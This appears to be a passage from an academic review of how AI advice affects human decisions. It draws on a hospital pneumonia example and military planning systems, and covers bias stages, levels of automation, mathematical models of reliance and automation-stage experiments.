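People bring their own biases to each stage. Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *BIASeD*, sort 20 of the roughly 200 known cognitive biases into five stages. They chose stages because there is no widely accepted theory of what causes the biases. Their stages are presentation, interpretation, value attribution, recall and decision, and each has four biases:

- **Presentation** includes the framing effect. "Nine in ten patients recover on this drug" may persuade a doctor more than "one in ten does not".
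- **Interpretation** includes the base rate fallacy, as when a doctor ignores how common heart failure is at this patient's age.
- **Value attribution** includes the halo effect. A doctor who has seen the software read fractures well may trust it too much about lungs.
- **Recall** includes the self-reference effect, which makes events that affected us directly easier to remember. A doctor may remember the pneumonia that led to a complaint far better than the ones that colleagues missed.
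- **Decision** includes the status quo bias, as when a doctor continues whatever treatment the ambulance crew began.

Recall is a useful addition to the three-stage scheme, since a doctor interprets a patient's case partly by remembering other patients. Gulati and colleagues put the preference for immediate rewards under interpretation, although it seems to belong with choosing. They put anchoring under presentation because a reference point triggers it, but in the hospital its effect would appear in the diagnosis.

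Gulati and colleagues also describe three ways for AI to enter the process. It can be something that people perceive and react to, such as a chatbot. It can assist with the decision, as the X-ray software does. Or it can observe people and give them feedback, like a program that notices that a doctor always stops looking after the first abnormal finding. One system can do all three. The paper is theoretical, and it says it is unclear whether these biases arise when people deal with AI, or how strongly. It also asks whether AI could learn to frame its explanations so that people trust them more, but better framing would raise trust in wrong advice as well as right advice.

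### Influence that runs backwards

Each output discussed so far affects the stage it was made for, and may also affect earlier stages. *Backward influence* is the hypothesis that a recommendation made for the selection stage changes which facts a person looks for and how the person interprets them.

Suppose the doctor reads the software's recommendation of antibiotics before examining the patient. The doctor infers that the software has found an infection, asks about fever and cough, and listens to the chest. None of this gives the doctor a reason to check the ankles. If the doctor happens to notice that they are swollen, a day spent standing now seems a good enough explanation. The doctor's findings then appear to support antibiotics independently, even though the recommendation influenced which findings the doctor collected.

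In the data-frame theory, a person's existing beliefs about a situation affect what they count as data. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) applies Boyd's similar view of orientation to AI. Software that supplies the orientation would influence what people observe as well as what they decide and do. Raska warns that handing orientation to opaque models trained on historical data may speed up sense-making but add new confusion about what is happening.

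Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke describe the same problem in decision support in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (2025). In most recommendation-based systems, the person starts from the system's output and has to reason backwards to make sense of it, which can introduce bias. Holmberg and colleagues doubt that making people commit to an answer first solves this, because that answer also becomes an anchor.

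The hypothesis could be wrong, or true only of some people. An experienced doctor may examine every breathless patient in the same way, whatever the screen shows. Another may still suspect heart failure but prescribe antibiotics because the software recommends them. The advice would then have changed only the selection. Researchers cannot distinguish this from backward influence by the prescription alone, so some experiments also record what people look at and believe. Backward influence could also help, since a correct recommendation of a drug that clears fluid might prompt the doctor to check the patient's ankles.

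If the hypothesis is right, the four levels of automation in Parasuraman and colleagues' model are not independent. A hospital that raises the level for selection could also change the examination, even if it leaves the examination entirely to doctors.

### One answer for every stage

The designers of the X-ray software chose its outputs in advance. A general-purpose assistant (a chatbot built on a language model) has no fixed set of outputs. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) points out that people use the same interface to look up facts, learn about something new, compare alternatives, analyse complex material and hand over parts of a judgement. If asked about the breathless patient, an assistant might summarise her record, name pneumonia as the most likely cause, recommend an antibiotic and draft the prescription, all in one answer.

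This makes it hard for a hospital to set a level for each stage, because the level depends on what the doctor types. A doctor may ask for information ("What does the guideline say about breathlessness?") and, within a minute, for a selection ("What should I prescribe?"). The parts of an answer may also share an error. If the assistant wrongly settles on pneumonia, it may pick out the facts in the record that fit pneumonia, forecast its course and recommend a drug for it. The doctor may take the agreement between the parts as confirmation, although they all depend on one mistake.

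*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* separates the authority a person gives an AI from the mental effort the AI demands of that person. A doctor can keep all the authority and still have to work through three dense pages of analysis. Less effort is not always better, however. The paper cites work by Chen and colleagues in which highly automated AI help with note-taking reduced people's effort at the time but also reduced how much they later understood and remembered. Intermediate forms of help could keep them more engaged.

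An agent can also use tools to carry out a task over many steps. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. An operator directs everything the agent does. A collaborator shares the planning and the work. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads, an approver gives consent in specified risky situations, and an observer only watches. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, and show how a developer could give an agent any of the five levels with the same tools and request. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses the levels to set how strictly an organisation should control an agent.

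These levels describe the user's role in the task as a whole, so they lose the distinction between stages that the four-class model introduced. For example, an agent might need a doctor's approval only to prescribe. By the time it asks, it has already read the record, chosen the tests and settled on a diagnosis. The doctor approves the last of several decisions and may know little about the others.

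### Six functions in a military system

Military planning systems raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists six functions that together define an AI decision support system for armed forces. Its baseline is the Maven Smart System, which the US military already uses, mainly to plan strikes. The report does not sort the functions by stage, but most of its examples can be assigned to one.

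| Function | What the software does | Stage it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in and connects reports, images, positions and supply data | Situation assessment, and interpretation where it links reports | Adds a new data stream during an operation and matches it to existing information |
| Generate | Produces information tailored to one user's role | All three | Shows an air defender possible threats and the units that could intercept them |
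| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | Whichever the user chooses | A user builds a display to develop and assess options in a novel situation |
| Automate | Performs steps needed to carry out a decision | Carrying out the act | Sends a fire order to an artillery unit after a person approves it |
| Share | Gives other users some or all of the knowledge base | The recipients' situation assessment and interpretation | Sends an automated summary to everyone concerned |
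| Interface | Exchanges data with other systems | Situation assessment and carrying out the act | Obtains the status of artillery units and sends them orders |

The "generate" function covers a whole decision, which for a senior artillery officer includes reporting likely threats, ranking them and suggesting which units should engage. If the officer fires at the wrong target, knowing that "generate" failed is not enough to tell whether the software missed an object, misjudged it or ranked it badly. "Share" can also affect decisions, because a summary that leaves something out may be another commander's only picture of the situation.

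Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also propose new uses for such systems. In one, the software would combine planned targets with units' reports of their remaining ammunition, and keep a draft supply order up to date for a commander to review. They note that the current reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. A commander who reviews only the draft order, at the selection stage, could approve a sensible plan based on wrong stock figures that entered during situation assessment.

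Software could also help with the 72-hour process by which the US military plans air strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would have human planners match weapons to targets, using information assembled by software. But they consider the next step, allocating and sequencing aircraft across all missions, ideal for software because it resembles the scheduling that delivery companies already automate. Both steps belong to selection, so the stage does not determine how much to automate. The second problem's well-defined structure seems to matter more. The proposed systems do not yet exist, so their expected benefits are untested.

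### Dividing the work

In *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, also for CSET, Wyatt Hoffman and Kim (2023) offer a simpler rule. They would use AI for narrow questions that suit it, leave problems such as interpreting an adversary's intent to people, and consider ruling AI out of some areas.

Some researchers argue that AI systems predict from patterns in data and can always fail unexpectedly, and that making a system more robust to one problem tends to reduce its performance or worsen another problem. In a crisis, wrong information from AI could lead leaders to escalate unintentionally. Leaders want AI because it might reduce their uncertainty about the enemy, but relying on it makes them uncertain whether the AI itself is working.

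Intent is especially hard to predict. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting physical events from predicting what people will do, and treats the enemy's next move as an uncertainty that AI cannot remove. Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions* illustrates this with the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy most needed to know how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, and he could not learn that from a count of missiles. Adversaries also adapt. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* argues that if AI becomes good at predicting the solution to a problem, a clever opponent will try to change the problem.

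Just Security concedes that judging an adversary's resolve was never foolproof and that humans tend to see intentions where there are none. The case for leaving intent to people therefore depends on showing that machines would do worse, or that their mistakes would be harder to catch. In a hospital, software might measure the pale patch while the doctor judges whether the patient will take her tablets at home. The case for leaving that judgment to the doctor is weaker, because the patient, unlike an adversary, is not trying to defeat the software.

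Other advice is about keeping people involved, however tasks are divided between them and the system. The FAA's *Automation*, a design standard from the US aviation regulator, requires designers to give users meaningful tasks at every level of automation. The reasons it gives are that people cannot stay aware of a system's state by watching passively, and that being less actively involved may slow their response in an emergency and erode their skills.

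Holmberg and colleagues think designers of decision support often automate a person's analysis when they mean to support it. They suggest adding friction at chosen points, such as questions that make the doctor reconsider, or presenting evidence for and against several diagnoses without recommending one. They accept that high automation may be better when stakes are low or time is short. Their paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) likewise asks researchers to study the roles that AI's information plays in complex decisions beyond serving as a second opinion.

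In a 2020 text for the STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that a single scale of automation assumes that more automation must mean less human control. He thinks the four classes refine the scale but still imply that full automation is the goal. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected. David Kaber, another human factors researcher, has questioned how useful stages and levels are for design. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of these concerns.

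Any fixed allocation must also account for who chooses the narrow questions. Someone has to decide that the software should answer "Is this pneumonia?" rather than "Why is this patient breathless?", and that choice excludes heart failure. Brookings expects AI to increase the need for people to decide which data to collect and which predictions to make. In Wyatt Hoffman and Kim's division of labour, then, some of the most important human judgement goes into setting the question. In a hospital, a manager who never met the patient may have set it a year earlier by buying the software.

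The best allocation also varies from case to case. A radiologist on the day shift may need only the raw image, while a junior doctor alone at night may do better with a suggested diagnosis. An update can make the software more reliable for one disease and less for another. But changing the allocation to suit each case creates the kind of coordination work that Parasuraman and colleagues warned about. If the software checks the heart shadow in some cases and the doctor in others, a case may go unchecked because the doctor assumes the software has covered it. A hospital that varies the allocation therefore has to tell the doctor, for every patient, what the software has and has not examined.

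## Mathematical models that separate errors by stage

A doctor who does not know what the software has examined may count the same finding twice, once from the software's output and once from seeing it themselves. A short calculation quantifies this mistake and two others that lead to the same prescription.

The *odds* of pneumonia are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that she does not. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often a piece of evidence turns up in patients with pneumonia than in patients without it. If the pieces of evidence are independent, so that within each group one piece gives no information about another, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

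posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence

Suppose 20% of breathless patients like this one have pneumonia, so the prior odds are 0.25. The software's output has a likelihood ratio of 16. The software has already used the pale patch on the X-ray, which would have a ratio of 4 by itself. The patient's record also contains a note that she had a vaccine against a common cause of pneumonia. The software does not read this note, which is independent of the software's output and has a ratio of 1/2. Antibiotics are worth giving once the probability of pneumonia reaches 0.75, or odds of 3.

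| What the doctor does | Stage of the error | Odds | Probability | Antibiotics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses each piece of evidence once | None | 0.25 × 16 × 1/2 = 2 | 0.67 | No |
| Never reads the note | Situation assessment | 0.25 × 16 = 4 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Counts the patch a second time | Interpretation | 0.25 × 16 × 4 × 1/2 = 8 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Reaches the right odds but follows the recommendation anyway | Selection | 2 | 0.67 | Yes |

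A hospital that records only prescriptions cannot distinguish the last three doctors. It can if it also asks each doctor for a probability, but only because the table contains just three errors. A doctor who reads the note but thinks the vaccine makes no difference also arrives at 0.80, as does one who believes that a third of such patients have pneumonia. Overlooking a fact and dismissing it have the same effect on the total, so researchers need another measurement, such as a record of where the doctor looked, or an assumption about how people think to tell them apart.

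### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell cases apart from how readily they say yes. Each patient gives the doctor evidence of some strength, and the doctor diagnoses pneumonia when the strength passes a *criterion*. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the average evidence from patients who have pneumonia and from those who do not. If both groups' evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread, then

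sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −1/2 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of pneumonia patients whom the doctor diagnoses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other patients whom the doctor wrongly diagnoses with pneumonia. The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the mean. A d′ of 0 means the doctor is guessing, and a positive c means the doctor is reluctant to diagnose pneumonia. Calculating d′ and c requires only the doctor's answers and the true diagnoses for many patients. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, the recommendations shifted the criterion, c, but left overall accuracy about the same.

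It is tempting to assign sensitivity to the first two stages and the criterion to selection, but the criterion also depends on beliefs. The evidence a doctor should demand is

required likelihood ratio = odds at which treatment is worthwhile ÷ prior odds

For the breathless patient, the criterion is 3 ÷ 0.25 = 12, and the evidence comes to only 8. A doctor who thinks pneumonia is more common, with prior odds of 0.5, needs just 6. A doctor with the right prior odds who is so afraid of missing pneumonia that they would treat at odds of 1.5 also needs 6. Both prescribe, and the criterion doesn't distinguish the first doctor's false belief from the second's different values. Similarly, a low sensitivity score doesn't distinguish overlooking findings from misreading them.

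The method can also measure how well people judge the advice itself, with a hit defined as adopting correct advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, did this with ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgements in all, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting false headlines. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of cases where it was wrong. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. The values are rough because the averages pool very different tasks, but they suggest that people are reluctant to change their minds and only slightly more willing to do so when the advice is correct. Berger and colleagues likewise conclude that people are poor at telling good advice from bad and use too little advice.

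They compare this arrangement with one in which nobody has to judge advice. A person and the AI answer separately, and a second person, who doesn't see the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. This alternative was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Accuracy still improved because the AI was right 77% of the time. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the alternative uses another person's knowledge in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so some of the gain may come from having an extra opinion.

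### Biases as exponents

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, put biases into Bayes' rule itself by raising each factor to a power:

posterior odds = (ratio for the case data)^α × (ratio for the AI's output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

For an unbiased person, all three exponents are 1. An exponent of 0 removes a factor, and one above 1 exaggerates it. Anchoring on the AI corresponds to a β above 1, and confirmation bias, which here means clinging to a prior belief, corresponds to a γ above 1. Using only the data that support one's view distorts α. Reacting to weak evidence for a conclusion by favouring the opposite one corresponds to a β below −1.

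Under the formula, different biases can lead to the same belief about the breathless patient when the vaccine note is the case data. A doctor who ignores the note (α = 0) reaches odds of 4. A doctor who anchors on the software (β = 1.25) also reaches 4, because 16^1.25 is 32, as does one who gives the prior odds half their proper weight (γ = 0.5). A doctor who counts the patch twice reaches 8, the same as a doctor with a β of 1.5. One patient is therefore not enough to estimate the exponents. Researchers would need many patients for whom the software's output, the other evidence and the prior odds vary separately. A change in the strength of the note, for example, would then change an anchored doctor's answer but not that of a doctor who ignores notes.

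The formula assumes that people perceive the case data and the AI's output as independent for a given diagnosis. In the hospital they are not independent, because the software has used the pale patch. If the case data include the patch, a doctor with all three exponents at 1 multiplies 0.25 × 16 × 4 × 1/2, gets 8, and prescribes. The model treats this doctor as unbiased, even though the doctor has counted the patch twice. Replacing the vaccine note with swollen ankles would cause a related problem, since heart failure can cause fluid to build up in both the lungs and the ankles of the same patient.

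In their experiments, Rastogi and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI rather than estimating the exponents. They reasoned that agreement rises with β if nothing else changes. In the first experiment, 47 people recruited online predicted whether students would pass a class from ten facts, such as their absences and weekly study hours. To encourage anchoring, the researchers overstated the AI's accuracy, telling participants it was 85%. On eight of the 36 test questions, the AI had answered correctly, but the researchers showed participants the opposite answer. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per question. On the eight altered questions, they disagreed with the answer shown 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

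This result cannot distinguish better situation assessment from less anchoring, because either would reduce agreement with a wrong AI. Rastogi and colleagues take it as evidence that time reduces anchoring, because moving away from a first answer takes effort. But someone with ten seconds to read ten facts has one second for each, so extra time may have let people read more of them, which would raise α and leave β alone.

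The effect of time looked weaker in their second experiment. They gave 479 people a similar task with an AI that lacked three of the ten facts, and in two groups allowed 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. On questions where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people given only this schedule were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for people who always had about 18 seconds. A group that also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high scored 43.8%. No group saw the confidence label without the schedule, so the label may have caused most of the improvement. People without any AI scored 61.8% on the same questions. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group.

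### Advice that changes the weights

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, did estimate the influence of advice on each person. In their model, advice changes how much each fact counts. A person without advice has a tendency to say yes of

H = sigmoid(w · x)

Here x lists the facts of the case, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w lists the weight the person puts on each. The sigmoid function converts the weighted total into a number between 0 and 1, and the person says yes above 0.5. If the AI's recommendation appears immediately, the weights become

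w + (2y − 1) × c × δ

The recommendation y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, c is the AI's confidence, and δ is a list of adjustments for that person. A positive δ makes every fact count a little more towards the AI's recommendation, and a negative δ makes the person lean away from it. People who answer before seeing the recommendation have one set of adjustments for advice that agrees with their answer and another for advice that contradicts it. When the software highlights facts without recommending anything, a number between 0 and 1 gives the share of the judgement that comes from the highlighted facts.

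The researchers tested the model with 202 people recruited online, who judged from six facts whether patients had diabetes. The AI was right 87% of the time. The researchers estimated the unaided weights from the answers of 53 people who worked without the AI. For everyone else, they used half of each person's answers to predict the other half. With immediate recommendations, the model predicted 80.0% of decisions correctly, compared with 76.8% for the best standard method they tested. With highlighting alone, it predicted 71.5% correctly, compared with 72.8% for a simple logistic regression. Immediate recommendations influenced people who scored well on a short test of reflective thinking more than those who scored badly. The researchers suggest that reflective people may have noticed how accurate the AI was.

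This evidence does not establish that the advice changed people's weights. A doctor could weigh the facts as usual and then favour the AI's recommendation, adding a fixed amount to the total whatever the facts were. That would be an effect on selection, whereas changed weights are an effect on interpretation. The logistic regression roughly describes this doctor, because it treats the recommendation as one more input, and with immediate advice it predicted worse than the model in *Decoding AI's Nudge*. However, the regression estimated each person's habits from 15 answers, while the nudge model started with weights from the unaided group. It may have predicted better because of that extra information. The unaided weights are also averages from other people, and they predicted only 67.3% of unaided decisions. If a participant has always given unusual weight to blood sugar, the model may attribute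 that to the AI.

### Overlooking a feature or misjudging it

The case for separating the first two stages more sharply comes partly from work on doctors. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) credits Agarwal and colleagues (2023) with documenting that doctors deviate from rational updating. But a deviation alone does not show which stage the error occurred in, because the doctor who missed the vaccine note and the one who counted the patch twice both deviate.

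In the model in *Attribution and Persuasion*, an X-ray has two possible features. The critical feature is present when the patient has the disease and absent otherwise, and the other feature is noise. The doctor's *attention* skill, π, is the probability of noticing a feature that is there, and the doctor's *comprehension* skill, p, is the probability of correctly judging which feature is critical. The AI has the same two skills at its own levels. These skills correspond closely to situation assessment and interpretation.

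The model assumes that nobody sees a feature that is absent. A doctor without AI diagnoses the disease on seeing a feature in the place they consider critical, and it follows that

hit rate = π × [p + (1 − p) × λ]

false-alarm rate = π × (1 − p) × λ

where λ is how often the noise feature is present. Take λ = 0.2. A doctor who notices 80% of features and judges their importance correctly 75% of the time catches 64% of cases. A doctor who notices only 64% of features but always judges them correctly catches 64% too. The first also gives a false diagnosis to 4% of patients without the disease, and the second never does. Overlooking a feature can't cause a false alarm in this model, so someone who knew λ could calculate both skills from the two rates.

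That calculation fails if doctors sometimes see patches that are not there. Three unknown skills would then have to be estimated from only two rates, and an inattentive doctor who also imagines patches could look like one with poor comprehension. The paper reports that its own results hold when such errors are allowed, but those results are about persuasion.

They find that a rational doctor always changes their mind when the AI points out a decisive feature the doctor had overlooked. If both saw the same features but disagree about which one matters, the doctor changes their mind only if the AI is sufficiently better at judging. When the AI gives a recommendation without reasons, the doctor can't tell which case applies, and the chance of having overlooked something can be enough to persuade them. An unexplained recommendation can therefore persuade a doctor who would have rejected it if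 the AI had given its reasons.

Withholding an AI's explanation can make its advice more persuasive, and this improves accuracy when doctors care about looking competent as well as about the patient. A rational doctor who cared only about the patient could always ignore an explanation, so seeing one should do no harm. When doctors also care about looking competent, weaker doctors reject good advice because the best doctors do, and the best doctors are more willing to accept a recommendation that comes without an explanation. In an extension of the model, doctors also investigate more when they cannot inspect the AI's reasons. But without those reasons, both the doctor and anyone studying the doctor lack the information that would show whether a disagreement was about attention or comprehension.

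### False beliefs from correct reasoning

The models described so far attribute mistakes to a failure to notice, weigh or choose properly. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) shows that a decision maker can do all three correctly and still do worse with AI than without it. The agent in the paper first uses a prediction to update its beliefs about how well a treatment works, then gives the treatment if the expected benefit exceeds a threshold.

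The prediction depends on how doctors treated past patients, as did the low-risk forecast based on patients whom doctors had admitted. Suppose software predicts that a cancer patient will live for two months. That prediction can support opposite decisions, depending on how the patients in the training data were treated. If they had minimal treatment, intensive treatment might extend her life. If they had the most intensive treatment available, it may be kinder to spare her that treatment.

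The paper's simulations use the equation

months of survival = 12 − 0.1 × weight + effect × dose

For a patient who weighs 80 kg, the first two terms come to 4 months. Past patients of that weight received 12 units of the drug on average, and each unit adds a month, so the software predicts 16 months. An agent who knows the past dose solves 16 = 4 + effect × 12 and gets the correct effect of 1 month per unit. An agent who is certain that past patients received 30 units solves 16 = 4 + effect × 30 and gets 0.4. Both agents must choose between 10 and 20 units, and they give the larger dose only if they expect it to add more than five months. The first agent expects ten extra months and gives the larger dose, while the second expects only four and gives the smaller one, so the second agent's patient loses ten months. The agents in the simulations are less certain about past doses, so their beliefs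 shift less, but by the same mechanism.

Nyberg and colleagues varied one belief at a time. When the agent was wrong only about the treatment's effect, the prediction corrected that belief and outcomes improved. When the agent was wrong only about how doctors had treated past patients, the prediction could turn a correct belief about the effect into a false one and make outcomes worse than they would be without the software. The error is entirely in the first step, because the agent applies its decision rule correctly. Telling such an agent what treatment the past patients had would therefore help it, while training it in how to reason would not.

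The simulations used synthetic data, with no human participants. With real doctors, treatment choices alone would not separate the two steps, because they show only whether the expected benefit exceeded the threshold. A doctor who expects four months and requires five withholds the larger dose, and so does one who expects eight and requires nine. The paper suggests asking doctors about their beliefs before introducing the software and then simulating what they would do with it. This would supply the missing information if doctors update their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, an assumption the paper acknowledges would need checking.

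### Two ways to lose accuracy

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish following the AI too often from following it in the wrong cases. They argue that researchers combine these two problems when they count a person as over-reliant for accepting any wrong recommendation, as they often do. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person takes the AI's answer. They compare the person with a rational decision maker who has the same information and must choose between the person's answer and the AI's.

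In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, the doctor and the software agree on 60, and 54 of those diagnoses are correct. Of the 40 patients on whom they disagree, 20 have clear X-rays and 20 have blurred ones. The software is right on 18 of the clear X-rays but only 6 of the blurred ones. The doctor follows the software on 15 X-rays in each group, without regard to image quality.

| What happens in the 40 disagreements | Symbol | Correct out of 100, on average |
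|---|---|---|
| The doctor always follows the software | R∅, the baseline | 78 |
| The doctor follows it on clear X-rays only | R, the benchmark | 86 |
| The doctor follows it 30 times, in the best 30 cases | Rᵐ | 82 |
| The doctor follows it on 15 clear and 15 blurred X-rays | B, actual performance | 76 |

The baseline is the better of always following the software and never following it. The two losses are

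reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R∅) = 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R∅) = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75

A general warning to trust the software less would address only the first loss. The doctor would recover the second by learning that the software does badly on blurred images. The losses add up to more than 1 here because the doctor does worse than someone who always follows the software.

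Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission questions with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations led them to rely on it too much. People did over-rely, but this lowered their performance very little, and nearly all of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. In a study of fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision maker would have gained little by consulting them. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it straight away, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have affected how much people relied on the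 AI more than how well they chose when to rely on it.

The method requires each person's own answer from before they saw the advice and an estimate of what a rational decision maker could have known. When every case is different, the main version of the calculation lets that decision maker learn from the outcomes, which exaggerates how well anyone could have told good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues report the same conclusions from a more cautious version. Like Berger and colleagues, they find that people are poor at telling good advice from bad, but the two analyses are not fully independent because both use data from the hotel review and re-arrest studies.

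Both losses arise after the doctor and the software have each produced an answer, so neither corresponds to a stage of examining the patient. If the doctor never looked at the ankles, that error is already in the doctor's answer. It lowers what any combination of the two answers could achieve, but it counts as neither kind of loss. Guo and colleagues also point out that discrimination loss can arise because a person misjudges either how likely the AI is to be right or how likely they are to be right themselves.

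### What response times add

Researchers can use the time people take to answer as well as the answers themselves. *Sequential sampling models in computational psychiatry* (2013) describes the *drift-diffusion model*, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. The *drift rate* is how fast the evidence moves towards a boundary. The distance between the boundaries represents how much evidence the person requires, and the starting point may be closer to one boundary if the person already favours that answer. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), a study of people's expectations of AI, includes a further parameter for the time spent on perception and movement.

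If a doctor sees "pneumonia is likely" before the X-ray, the advice could move the starting point towards that answer or change the drift. A shifted starting point affects quick answers most, because in slower ones the evidence has had time to outweigh it. A change in drift affects slow answers too.

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) fitted a model of this family to people's judgments of whether aircraft would come too close to each other. The 24 participants made 2,400 decisions each, either unaided or with advice from an automated aid that was right 90% of the time. Wrong advice made them slower and less accurate. According to the fitted model, the advice slowed the build-up of evidence for the answer it contradicted, so people still had to take in some evidence from the display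 and could not answer from the advice alone. In the model, the advice therefore acts while people are gathering evidence, before any last-moment decision to obey it.

*Automated decision aids* describes another experiment with the same kind of task, in which the aid was right either 75% or 95% of the time. The less reliable aid had smaller effects on people's answers and response times. When people answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than on matching decisions without an aid, which suggests that they had to overcome the advice's influence. *A race to belief* (2025) uses a drift-diffusion model to study whether people choose to consult an AI or a human. People leaned towards the AI in situations about knowledge and towards the human in social ones. The starting point was almost midway between the two options in both kinds of situation, so the difference was in the drift.

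These models work best with large numbers of quick, similar decisions between two answers. A doctor may spend half an hour on one patient and receive a blood result partway through, so the time to a prescription depends as much on the laboratory as on the doctor's thinking. The drift rate also does not separate the first two stages, because evidence against pneumonia builds up slowly both in a doctor who has not seen the patient's swollen ankles and in one who has seen them but thinks they mean little.

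## Experiments that automate one stage at a time

Researchers can also separate the stages by giving one of them to a machine and seeing what changes. In these experiments, people do a simulated task, such as landing an aircraft in icy weather. Some work unaided, some see the machine's interpretation of the situation, and others see the action it recommends. The machine is usually right, but the experimenter makes it fail on some trials.

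A hospital could test the X-ray software this way by showing one group of doctors only "pneumonia is likely" and another only "give antibiotics". It could then score how well each doctor treats each patient and compare the scores with those of unaided doctors. The figures below are invented.

| Output | Gain when right | Loss when wrong | Average effect if right 80% of the time | Average effect if right 95% of the time |
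|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 10 | 10 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Treatment | 12 | 30 | 3.6 | 9.9 |

With these figures, the recommended treatment is the better output only if the software is right more than about 91% of the time, so a test in which the software never failed would always favour the recommended treatment.

In these experiments, "failure" can mean that the machine gives a wrong output and the person isn't told, which tests whether people notice the mistake. It can also mean that the machine breaks down completely, which tests whether people can still do the task by hand. A doctor might be good at one and bad at the other, and much of the later argument over these experiments is about which kind of failure they used.

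### Status or recommendation

In 1990, Crocoll and Coury gave students a simulated air-defence task in which they had to identify aircraft. An imperfect aid provided either information about an aircraft's status or a recommendation. The aid's mistakes hurt performance more when it made recommendations than when it gave only status information.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found the same pattern among professional pilots in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Each of 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice built up on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which showed information about the icing, and nine had a command display, which showed how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots using either one did worse than pilots with no aid. The harm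 was greater with the command display, and also greater when the wrong information was about a kind of icing the pilots did not know well. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Wrong status information was also harmful, so moving the machine to an earlier stage reduced the harm from its mistakes but did not eliminate it. A pilot who believes a false report about ice can choose a sensible response to a problem the aircraft does not have. The doctor who reads "pneumonia is likely" can be misled in the same way.

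Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) also varied how reliable the automation was. They asked 18 people in a simulated command post to decide which unit should attack which target. The computer either organised the relevant information or gave advice about the decision, in one of three forms that differed in how much choice they left the person. It was right either 60% or 80% of the time. At 80% reliability, its mistakes reduced accuracy more when it advised on the decision than when it only organised information. At 60%, its mistakes reduced accuracy substantially with both kinds of help.

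A likely reason is that people with the more reliable computer had less cause to check its advice. People who saw only information still had to work out a choice themselves, and might have noticed that something did not fit. If so, the advantage of status information depends on how much people trust the machine, and may be largest for reliable ones. This is a problem for hospitals, which would be most tempted to move from diagnosis to treatment advice once the software had proved reliable.

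These comparisons change more than which stage is automated. A display that recommends an action usually depends on an interpretation, so it automates both stages. If it shows only the action, the pilot can't see the interpretation. A command display might therefore do more harm because it gives advice, or because it hides a wrong interpretation. If the hidden interpretation is the problem, a designer could keep the advice and show the reason for it. A pilot's control inputs also don't show whether the pilot stopped looking for evidence, which Layton, Smith and McCoy studied more directly in flight-planning experiments.

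### When a person and a machine share a stage

Sarter and Schroeder compared a machine's help at different stages. Endsley and Kaber also varied who did the work at each stage in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They divided a task into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it, and assigned each function to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times.

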